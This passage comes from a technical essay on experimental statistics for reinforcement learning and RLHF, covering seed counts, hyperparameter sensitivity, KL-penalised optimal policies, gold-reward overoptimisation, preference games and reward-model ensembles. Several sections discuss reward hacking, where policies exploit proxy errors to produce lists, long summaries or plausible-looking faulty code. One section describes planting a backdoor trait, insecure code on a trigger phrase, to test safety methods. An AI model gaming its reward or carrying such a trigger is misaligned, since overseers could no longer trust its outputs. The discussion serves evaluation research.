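Some training set-ups vary much less than that. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, with three seeds per condition. The standard deviation of the main score was at most about half a point for 32-billion-parameter models and 0.7 to 1 point for 7-billion-parameter models. By the formula above, four runs per method would be enough to detect a gain of 2 points if the true standard deviation were 1 point.

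But three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution and three runs give a standard deviation of 0.5, the true value could be anywhere between about 0.3 and 3.1. With ten runs, the range would be about 0.35 to 0.9. Researchers who rely on a small pilot can therefore plan far too few runs for the main experiment, and Knopov and Shvai advise planning with an upper bound on the pilot's variance.

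*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for training agents under safety constraints, uses 20 seeds in each of eight environments to calculate how wide the 95 percent interval would be with fewer. Averaged over tasks, the margin on either side was about 90 percent of the mean score with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. With three seeds, the ranking of the methods was still unclear. With ten, the margin ranged from about 5 percent on the easiest tasks to 30 percent on the hardest, so a fixed number of seeds would be too many for some tasks and too few for others.

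Pairing seeds may reduce the number of runs needed. The experimenter trains both methods with the same seeds and analyses the difference for each seed, so luck that affects both methods alike cancels out. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that this helps if the two methods' results are positively correlated across seeds. If they are uncorrelated, pairing gives the same precision as using separate seeds.

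Reveron-Fonseca's agents seem close to the uncorrelated case. The scores had standard deviations of 8.7 points with memory and 8.2 without, so the difference between unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of 12 points. The paired differences varied by about as much. Detecting a gap of 10 points took 11 pairs of runs, and detecting a gap of 5 points took 43.

Turning a score into a yes-or-no verdict can greatly increase the number of runs a comparison needs. Reveron-Fonseca counted an agent as having acquired the task if its success rate passed a threshold at two consecutive checks. When the same saved agents replayed the same maps with different random action choices, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Evaluation noise made up 76 percent of the variance in the verdict, though the estimate is imprecise. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in the share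 of agents that acquired the task would take 93 seeds, or 46 if each agent were evaluated three times. A convergence criterion in a pricing study is also a yes-or-no verdict, so it makes sense to save the trained agents and repeat the evaluation.

Claiming that two methods perform equally well requires its own test, because a difference that is not statistically significant may only mean that the experiment had too few runs. Knopov and Shvai use equivalence testing, in which the experimenter first chooses a margin too small to matter. The methods count as equivalent only if the whole 90 percent interval for their difference lies inside that margin. Claiming that a new training method leaves a safety score unchanged requires this kind of test.

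Knopov and Shvai tested whether two ways of training an image model were equivalent, using two runs of each. The measure was AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of familiar from unfamiliar images. The methods differed by less than 0.006, which was within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the test did not show that they were equivalent. With that much variation between runs, two runs per method gave about a 3 percent chance of showing equivalence. An 80 percent chance would take 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical. The figure of 12 is very uncertain because it is based on so few runs, and its approximate 95 percent range is 4 to 3,542. Knopov and Shvai don't rely on their formula when it gives fewer than five runs, and advise using five instead.

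### What averages hide

Researchers in reinforcement learning have argued about random seeds since Henderson and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, which showed that two groups of five runs, differing only in their seeds, could look like two different algorithms. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues published methods for experiments with only a few runs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal's group found that several well-known improvements on a set of Atari games disappeared or reversed once they allowed for statistical uncertainty. They recommended reporting intervals computed from resampled runs and the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

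Both recommendations have caught on, though the number of runs still varies. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, reports the interquartile mean over five seeds and describes this way of summarising results as accepted by the community. *XQCfD* (2026), which is about learning from earlier data, uses ten seeds.

The interquartile mean is a poor choice if rare failures matter. Suppose that 17 of 20 runs score 90 and three score zero. The ordinary mean is 76.5, but the interquartile mean is 90 because it drops the bottom quarter of runs, which includes all three failures. Patterson and colleagues make the same objection. They saw rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested, including agents that learned to jump off a cliff immediately. They consider the interquartile mean most useful for combining scores from many environments, some of which are trivially easy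 or almost impossible.

A small experiment can also miss rare failures. In one of Patterson and colleagues' environments, about 5 percent of DQN runs did very badly. A set of ten runs will include none of these failures about 60 percent of the time, and the experimenter will then see a high average with little spread. In this case, about 30 runs were enough to estimate the mean accurately. Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim and that even 30 can be too few when the scores are heavily skewed.

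A confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards zero width as runs accumulate, even if the runs themselves differ widely, so it doesn't show how individual runs will turn out. To show that, Patterson and colleagues recommend a *tolerance interval*, which covers a stated share of future runs with a stated confidence. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, it takes 46 runs for the range from the lowest to the highest score to cover 90 percent of future runs with 95 percent confidence. With fewer runs, plotting every run is less misleading than any summary.

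Patterson and colleagues also repeated a well-known comparison between DDPG, the algorithm from the price duopoly, and a newer one called SAC. They used 30 runs on a simulated running task, compared with five in the original article. SAC's average was lower than in the article, and its runs varied more. The average matched when they added 10,000 steps of random exploration at the start, which appeared in some of the published code but not in the article. The runs still varied more than in the original until Patterson and colleagues kept only the best five of the 30 seeds. This shows that selecting seeds can produce such a result, though it doesn't prove that the original researchers did so. With better hyperparameters for DDPG, and without the extra exploration for either algorithm, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better.

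### Measuring sensitivity to settings

More runs at one setting do not show what would happen at another. *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, includes a case study that trained 20 agents at each of four PPO settings to defend a simulated network. One setting was the default of a popular library, and each of the others changed a single hyperparameter. Performance differed drastically between settings, so 20 runs at the default would have given a precise estimate for that setting only.

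In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White proposed a single number to measure how much an algorithm depends on tuning. They tested PPO and six variants of it in five environments with simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots. They tried five values for each of four hyperparameters, or 625 settings, and did 200 runs for every combination of setting, algorithm and environment. The total was about 4.3 million runs, which took roughly four and a half years of GPU time.

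The score of a run was its average reward over the whole of training. Rewards in the five environments have very different scales, so Adkins and colleagues rescaled them. In each environment, 0 stands for the 5th percentile of all observed scores and 1 for the 95th. They then defined sensitivity as

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \; - \; \max_h \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \Gamma(e,h),$$

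where $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the rescaled average score of setting $h$ in environment $e$, and $|E|$ is the number of environments. The first term is the score when the experimenter picks the best setting for each environment separately. The second is the score of the best single setting for all of them.

Here is an example with two environments and two settings:

| Setting | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
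|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Best for each environment | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

The best single setting is B, with 0.7. Tuning for each environment gives 0.85, so Φ is 0.15.

Each of the six variants normalizes some quantity inside PPO. Many researchers expected this to make PPO easier to tune, but no variant both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity Φ. Three variants normalize the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. All three raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity, and in two of them the sensitivity rose by more than the score. A researcher who compared only tuned scores would miss this increase and see only three improvements. Normalizing the agents' observations may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the intervals are too wide to be sure.

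Φ does not measure how many settings work or how badly the others fail. It is zero for an algorithm with one setting that scores 1 everywhere and 624 settings that score 0 everywhere. It is also zero for an algorithm that scores 0.1 at every setting, which is why Adkins and colleagues plot Φ against the tuned score.

In a single environment, Φ is always zero because its two terms are the same. Φ is also zero if we treat Graf and colleagues' two learning-rate grids as two environments and use the convergence rate as the score, because some pairs of learning rates converged in all ten runs in both grids, even though many other pairs failed. Someone who needs to know what happens if a setting is slightly wrong should also report the share of settings that score above an acceptable level and the results of the worst settings.

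How failed runs are handled matters for the same reason. Adkins and colleagues dropped settings where more than 10 percent of runs diverged. For the remaining settings, they averaged only the runs that did not diverge. This has little effect on a search for the best setting, but it would hide part of the risk from anyone interested in failures. Patterson and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, advise against discarding diverged runs.

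Φ is also vulnerable to maximization bias, because its first term takes the highest average in each environment separately. If 625 settings were equally good and each average had a standard error of 0.05, noise alone would produce a Φ of about 0.09 over five environments. This is a minor concern with 200 runs per setting, but in a smaller replication with three runs per setting, noise could easily look like sensitivity.

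The value also depends on the choice of environments. Adkins and colleagues point out that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy environments in which every setting does well. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) objects to aggregate scores in general, because the ranking of algorithms changes between environments. It recommends tuning in one set of environments and comparing algorithms in another.

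Two algorithms with the same Φ can need very different amounts of tuning. Adkins and colleagues added a second measure, *effective hyperparameter dimensionality*, which is the smallest number of hyperparameters an experimenter must tune for each environment to reach 95 percent of the fully tuned score, with the others kept at the values of the best single setting. In the example above, 95 percent of 0.85 is about 0.81. Setting B reaches only 0.7, so at least one hyperparameter needs tuning. For some PPO variants, tuning three of the four hyperparameters gave nearly all the benefit, while for others tuning each additional one helped about equally.

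The measure doesn't predict which hyperparameters will matter elsewhere. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that most of the sensitivity usually comes from a few hyperparameters. The learning rate mattered most for every algorithm in 54 Atari games, but the pattern was less consistent in 57 environments with continuous actions. For the ACT algorithm, the learning rate mattered most overall, but in five of those environments the main source of variation was the action horizon, which is how many future actions the policy outputs at once.

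## What can replace the equilibrium benchmark in RLHF

An RLHF run can go wrong because training optimised the reward badly or because the reward was wrong. For a fixed reward model, the best possible policy has an exact formula, so researchers can define how far any run falls short of it. They have no such formula for whether the reward matches what people want, so they have to rely on substitutes.

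### The best policy for a fixed reward model

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be the probability that the starting model, called the reference model, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward model's score for that answer. RLHF with a penalty for drifting looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

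averaged over prompts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. The hyperparameter $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring answer, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out. With it, the best policy is

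$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then divides by the normalising constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this policy is the best, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into $J$ cancels the reference model and leaves

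$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ is never negative, and it is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$. The maximum is therefore $\beta \log Z$, which only $\pi^*$ reaches, and any other policy falls short by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a similar short proof. Like the best-response gain in a pricing game, this shortfall measures how much the learner could still gain by switching to the best policy.

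Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. The better answer's weight is $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and the other's is 1, so the best policy gives the better answer 88 percent of the time. A policy that gives it 73 percent of the time has a KL divergence of 0.084 from the best policy and scores about 0.04 lower on the KL-penalized objective. A policy that always gives the better answer earns a higher average reward than the best policy, but scores 0.06 lower on the objective because it is too far from the reference policy. A report that gave only average rewards would rank these policies wrongly.

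The benchmark depends on $\beta$, the weight on the penalty. If $\beta$ were 1, the policy at 73 percent would be the best one. Shortfalls from the benchmark can therefore be used to judge how well training worked at each value of $\beta$, but not to decide which value is better. Experimenters usually set $\beta$ by a parameter search, according to *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024). Some papers use $\beta$ for the inverse of this weight, so readers have to check whether a larger $\beta$ means a stronger or a weaker penalty.

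Even perfect training may not bring the shortfall to zero. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the best policy with any setting of its weights.

### Measuring the shortfall when the constant is unknown

$Z$ is difficult to calculate exactly because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model writes), there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) calls the exact calculation infeasible for this reason.

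Averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over a sample of the reference model's answers can give an estimate of $Z$ that is far too low. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.5 and one answer in a million has a reward of 10, while all the others have a reward of 0. The rare answer contributes about 485 to $Z$ and the rest contribute 1. A sample of 10,000 answers will miss the rare one 99 percent of the time. The estimate of the best attainable $J$ will then be 0 instead of 3.1, and a run that never found the rare answer would appear to be perfectly optimised.

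Some training algorithms replace $\log Z$ with the average reward divided by the penalty weight. That may be adequate for updating a policy, but it makes a poor benchmark. In the two-answer example, it would put the best attainable value at 0.5, but the policy at 73 percent reaches 0.675.

Runs can be compared without $Z$. If two runs share the same reward model, reference model, prompts and $\beta$, then $\beta \log Z$ is the same for both, so the gap between their values of $J$ is exactly the gap between their shortfalls. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) recommends reward minus KL penalty as a measure of training methods for this reason. In a sweep, this measure shows how far each run is behind the best run, which is a lower bound on its shortfall. It can't show whether every run is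 far from the best possible policy.

Measuring the absolute shortfall requires an estimate of $Z$ with known bounds. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans et al., 2024) bounds $\log Z$ from above and below. Its method generates many answers in parallel, token by token, and repeatedly copies the partial answers that seem most likely to end with a high reward. The bounds converge on the true value as the number of parallel answers grows.

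They used the bounds to check PPO on three short-text tasks with small models. The targets correspond to a penalty weight of 1, so the KL divergence from the best policy equals the shortfall. PPO's shortfall was 0.98 for writing toxic stories and 1.04 for one-star reviews, but 19.37 for filling in 15 missing tokens before a given continuation. Another training method reached 13.27 on that last task, so at least 6.10 of PPO's shortfall was avoidable.

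The upper bound requires at least one exact sample from the best policy, which can be hard to get. In a stricter version of the toxic-story task, finding one by trial and error could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. The lower bound on $\log Z$ alone gives only a lower bound on the shortfall, which can show that a run was badly optimised but not that it was optimised well. The newly trained opponents in the electricity auctions of Xu and colleagues have the same limitation.

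### Gold-reward experiments

To study errors in the reward, researchers can replace human raters with a large reward model and treat its scores as the truth. This *gold reward model* labels pairs of answers, and a smaller proxy reward model learns from the labels. The researchers then optimise a policy against the proxy and score the result with the gold model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the best-known version in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they held back a tenth of these for validation. They optimised against each proxy with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

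The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$G_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad G_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still fitted. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

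Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold score rises more slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must be of some other kind. Very large errors may be more common than a normal distribution allows, and according to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), the KL penalty doesn't protect against such errors.

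These curves come from a narrow range of training settings. Gao and colleagues used mostly default PPO hyperparameters and acknowledged that others might produce different trends. They also found that the KL penalty did no more than early stopping would, but warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning experiments, so those runs don't optimise the objective $J$ with a positive $\beta$.

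Later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

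*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In the paper's theoretical model, the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Data therefore have strongly diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent.

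The experiments fit this law well, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy and noiseless labels. But plain $\log M$ fitted that proxy almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the results for that proxy don't single out the law. For the two larger proxies, with noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured the square-root form over plain $\log M$. Aouad and colleagues picked the amount of optimisation at which the gold score peaked. Nobody can see that peak in real RLHF, so their figures show what the data could support if the experimenter knew when to stop.

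To separate the two kinds of error, they drew 8,192 answers from the reference model for each of 128 prompts and weighted each answer in proportion to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the proxy's score. This approximates the best policy for that proxy without training one, so any loss of gold reward comes from the proxy, not PPO. The method can't represent a policy that relies on answers missing from the sample. It also can't match a run that has diverged too far from the original, because reweighting 8,192 samples allows a divergence of at most $\log 8{,}192 \approx 9$.

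The main weakness of gold-reward experiments is that they treat the gold model's mistakes as the truth. If people tend to prefer confident answers even when those answers are wrong, the gold model may have learned that preference, and a proxy that copies it will get a perfect score. The experiments show how errors from a small model or too little data grow under optimisation, but they can't detect an error that the gold model shares with the people who trained it.

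Testing the proxy on held-back comparisons takes fewer resources, but it doesn't directly measure how well the proxy holds up under optimisation. Those comparisons usually involve answers from the starting model, while the trained policy moves towards answers that the proxy has seldom seen. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that several earlier evaluations separate a reward model's accuracy from the performance of the policy trained on it. Gao and colleagues suspected that proxies with equal loss on held-back data would hold up equally well under optimisation, but found only weak evidence for this.

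### Preference games

A reward model gives every answer one score, so it can't represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, 70 percent of the time in each case. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would score all three answers the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives such cycles as the reason for treating the problem as a game in which two policies compete to give the preferred answer.

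*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) takes the Nash equilibrium of this game as the goal of training. A policy at the equilibrium wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. The standard measure of distance from it is the *duality gap*, and for a policy $\pi$ playing both sides it is

$$\max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. A policy that always answers A loses to C 70 percent of the time, so its gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A policy that picks each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent, and its gap is 0. The gap is the sum of the two players' best-response gains, which is the exploitability measure used for games with hidden information.

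RLHF therefore has a kind of equilibrium benchmark, but it depends on a learned model of preferences and on the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) defines separate gaps for the games with and without the penalty, and each gap is zero only at the equilibrium of its own game. Researchers should state which gap they report.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that the game with the penalty has exactly one equilibrium and that its algorithm, Nash-MD, reaches it for tabular policies. Its language-model experiments on text summarisation used neural-network versions of the method. For a language model, an experimenter has to train an opponent and again gets only a lower bound on the gap. A small gap shows only that no known opponent gives answers the preference model ranks higher, and if that model favours flattering answers,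 the equilibrium policy will too.

### Small tasks and planted traits

Some tasks are small enough that we can calculate the right answer exactly. Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a small language model complete the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. They listed unacceptable words, mostly swear words, and added up the probabilities of all completions that contained one, which took about 50,000 evaluations of the model.

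PPO and another standard algorithm quickly made bad completions rarer, but then hardly improved. As the model stopped producing such completions, training had fewer of them to learn from. Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, searches for low-reward completions and trains against them, which made bad completions much rarer still. All the methods earned nearly the same average reward. In a longer task, an experimenter who had only sampled answers to go on could easily have missed the difference.

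An experimenter who sets the true reward can also calculate the whole shortfall, including the part caused by errors in learning the reward. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) started with such tasks to test a method for choosing which pairs of answers people should label. With 200 training prompts and 16 candidate answers per prompt, their method's average shortfall was 4 to 44 percent smaller than one rival's and 58 to 61 percent smaller than another's.

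They then moved to more realistic tasks, where they had to accept weaker standards. For film reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied the reward, and they compared the reward that policies earned at each KL divergence. For a chat assistant, they had no explicit reward, so they used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the model's answers were better than the preferred answers in the dataset. Their method beat simple ways of choosing pairs in every task, which is some evidence that the small tasks were a useful guide. But the largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, and a win rate doesn't show how far a policy is from the best one.

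Planted traits provide a known answer in a full-sized model. The experimenter trains a model to misbehave in a specific way, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, so anyone testing a safety method knows what it should remove or detect. Testers can then count successes over settings and seeds, much as Graf and colleagues counted converged runs. If a method removed the trait in 14 of 20 runs, the exact 95 percent interval for its success rate would be 46 to 88 percent.

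Such a count applies to the planted trait and the way the experimenter planted it. A habit a model learned from a few thousand similar examples may be easier to remove than one that developed gradually during reinforcement learning. Planting the trait in several ways would give some idea of how much this matters. A method that fails on planted traits has a clear problem, but success on them is weaker evidence that it works on traits nobody planted.

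### Fresh human judgement

The most direct test of the reward is to show the trained policy's answers to people whose judgements weren't used in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises this because a high reward-model score isn't enough evidence of a good policy. It also recommends adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

Human judgement is noisy, however. Korbak and colleagues collected figures from earlier RLHF studies, in which annotators agreed with each other 68 to 72 percent of the time and with the researchers 63 to 77 percent. They conclude that this disagreement makes it problematic to speak of a true reward. New judges from the same pool as the original ones can also share their biases. Many studies recruited annotators only in the United States, or only in the United States and Southeast Asia.

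The number of human comparisons needed rises quickly in a sweep. If people prefer a new policy's answers to a baseline's 55 percent of the time, a study needs about 780 independent comparisons for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 52 percent it needs about 4,900. A sweep of 20 settings with ten seeds each produces 200 policies, and 780 comparisons for each would come to 156,000. A realistic study would have people judge only some of the runs. Choosing those runs at random, or at least before seeing their scores, prevents researchers from picking the ones that make the method look better than it is.

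Language models are much cheaper judges, but using one means adopting another gold reward. Its preferences may differ from people's, and it may share errors with the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* uses a separate ranking for each evaluator, which makes it possible to see whether a conclusion depends on the judge.

Human raters can also be wrong. Someone who skims a long program may prefer the version with a hidden fault, and policies trained on such preferences will learn to produce code that looks right. When an independent check is available, such as running the program, it is better evidence than more ratings.

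### Does a substitute only move the problem?

One objection is that every substitute relies on a standard that somebody chose. Checking the proxy against a gold model or human judges moves the doubt from the proxy to the gold model or the judges. The objection is correct about whether the reward is right, which none of these methods can establish in general.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target for the policy from failing to reach it. The shortfall from the target measures only the second failure, and measuring it requires no view about human values. If runs with the same reward model have very different shortfalls, training is unreliable, whatever people want. If all the shortfalls are small but new judges dislike the answers, better optimisation won't help, and the reward model needs attention.

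The two errors can also offset each other. If the reward model swaps the rewards of the two answers in the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, a perfectly optimised policy gives the worse answer 88 percent of the time and falls short by 0.76 when measured against the true reward. A poorly optimised policy that gives the worse answer 73 percent of the time falls short by 0.50. Reducing optimisation error therefore makes the result worse, as happens beyond the peak of the gold-reward curves. A small optimisation error is reassuring only if there is separate evidence that the reward model is accurate.

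The substitutes therefore have to be chosen by the kind of error that a claim needs to rule out:

| Substitute | Optimisation error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus KL penalty | Differences between runs only | Not measured |
| Bounds on $Z$ | Measured, so far for short texts | Not measured |
| Gold reward | Separable if the proxy's best policy is also estimated | Measured against the gold model |
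| Duality gap | Lower bound for language models | Not measured, but allows preference cycles |
| Small exact task | Measured exactly | Measured exactly if the true reward is known |
| Planted trait | Not separated | Reveals only failures on the planted trait |
| Fresh human judgement | Not separated | Reveals errors that the judges notice |

The pricing benchmark also depends on a choice, because the price of 1.473 is right only for the demand formula that the economist picked, but other people can check it. If developers publish their gold model, others can check it in a similar way by rescoring the same answers and testing whether a different gold model changes the ranking of the settings.

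## How much reward models and RLHF runs vary

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can be equally accurate on held-out data and still favour different answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured this with 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each resulting model five times on the data for the task. The tasks were summarising forum posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news without factual errors.

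### Equal accuracy, different rewards

The seeds hardly affected accuracy. On forum posts, the largest reward models, with 3 billion parameters, judged an average of 71.4 percent of held-out comparisons correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points across all 25 models.

The models disagreed more about which answer was best. Given 16 answers to the same prompt, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since several of the 16 answers may be about equally good, and two models choosing at random would disagree 94 percent of the time. It is more worrying that each model scored its own top choices higher than other models did, as maximization bias would predict. Models from other pretraining runs scored those answers much lower, and models from the same pretraining run scored them in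 between. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model therefore share mistakes, and comparing only such copies understates how much reward models vary.

As Eisenstein and colleagues used RLHF to train policies to summarise forum posts, pairs of reward models agreed less and less on how to rank a policy's answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Each policy moves towards the answers that its own reward model overrates, and a reward model from another seed would have moved it towards different ones.

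*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced an early OpenAI study of summarisation with four seeds at each of three model sizes. Reward-model accuracy again varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points, but at 2.8 billion parameters the spread of a reward model's scores differed between seeds by about 15 percent. The best policy depends only on the ratio of the reward to the KL weight $\beta$, so at the same $\beta$, a seed with a 15 percent wider spread has an effective KL penalty about 13 percent weaker.

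The average score also varied, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points at that size. Adding a constant to every score leaves the best policy unchanged, but Huang and colleagues give any summary without an end marker a fixed score of −1, which is a harsher penalty when the other scores are higher. They reduce this problem by shifting each reward model's scores so that human-written summaries average zero.

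A reward model's accuracy also doesn't fully predict how well it will train a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the most accurate reward model was not necessarily the most effective, and that the best choice depended on the starting policy. A policy learns little from a reward model that gives nearly the same score to all of the policy's answers, even if it ranks them correctly. But the reward model with the most varied scores was inaccurate, and training on it raised its own reward the most without a matching rise in the true reward.

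### What ensembles fix

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five reward models. They used the largest reward models to pick the best of several sampled summaries of forum posts, then used a bigger reward model to compare the picks with samples from the starting policy. Picks by single reward models won 85.3 percent of the time. Ensembles that differed only in the fine-tuning seed won 87.3 percent, and ensembles that also differed in pretraining won 90 percent. The bigger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some errors with the ensembles, but the ensembles' picks also did better when a separately trained language model judged them.

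*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports more optimistic results from gold-reward experiments. When the ensemble's scores were combined cautiously, for example by taking the lowest, the gold score did not fall under best-of-$n$ sampling. PPO, repeated with three seeds, also needed a small KL penalty to prevent a fall. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less compute, in which three reward models share everything except their last layer. Averaged over three seeds, it also resisted overoptimization better than a single reward model. But the paper's proxy and gold models belong to the same model family, so the experiment could easily miss errors common to both.

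Eisenstein and colleagues trained assistants using five reward models that had been pretrained differently. Policies trained on three of them came to write about half their answers as lists, as did the policy trained on the whole ensemble. The human preference data showed that this was an error, since only about 8 percent of the answers in it were lists, and lists were no more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones. When the task was to summarize forum posts, training with an ensemble doubled the length of the summaries.

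*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the best policy for it approaches the best policy for the average of all the reward models that the training procedure could produce. The error from using only $n$ models shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so going from five models to 20 halves it. Any bias that all the models share stays in the average, so agreement between reward models from several seeds shows that the training procedure is repeatable, but not that its rewards are right.

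### Repeating the whole pipeline

Huang and colleagues used the same four seeds for the starting model, the reward model and PPO, so their results show how much the whole pipeline varies. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries over human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time.

At 1 billion parameters, two of the four runs went badly wrong. Their policies reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and ran words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time. Both runs still did better on PPO's objective, reward minus KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalties were about 2.5 and 4.25 points, but the reward models' scores rose by more than the penalties. A report that ranked the runs by this objective would have ranked these two highest.

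With two failures in four runs, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is 7 to 93 percent, too wide to tell how common such failures are. The choice of judge may also have contributed to the low preference rates. The smallest reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 percent of comparisons, which is below chance, so low preference rates are unsurprising for policies trained hard against them. Because the seed changed every stage at once, it's unclear whether the reward model or the PPO stage caused the failures.

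### Effects of the training settings

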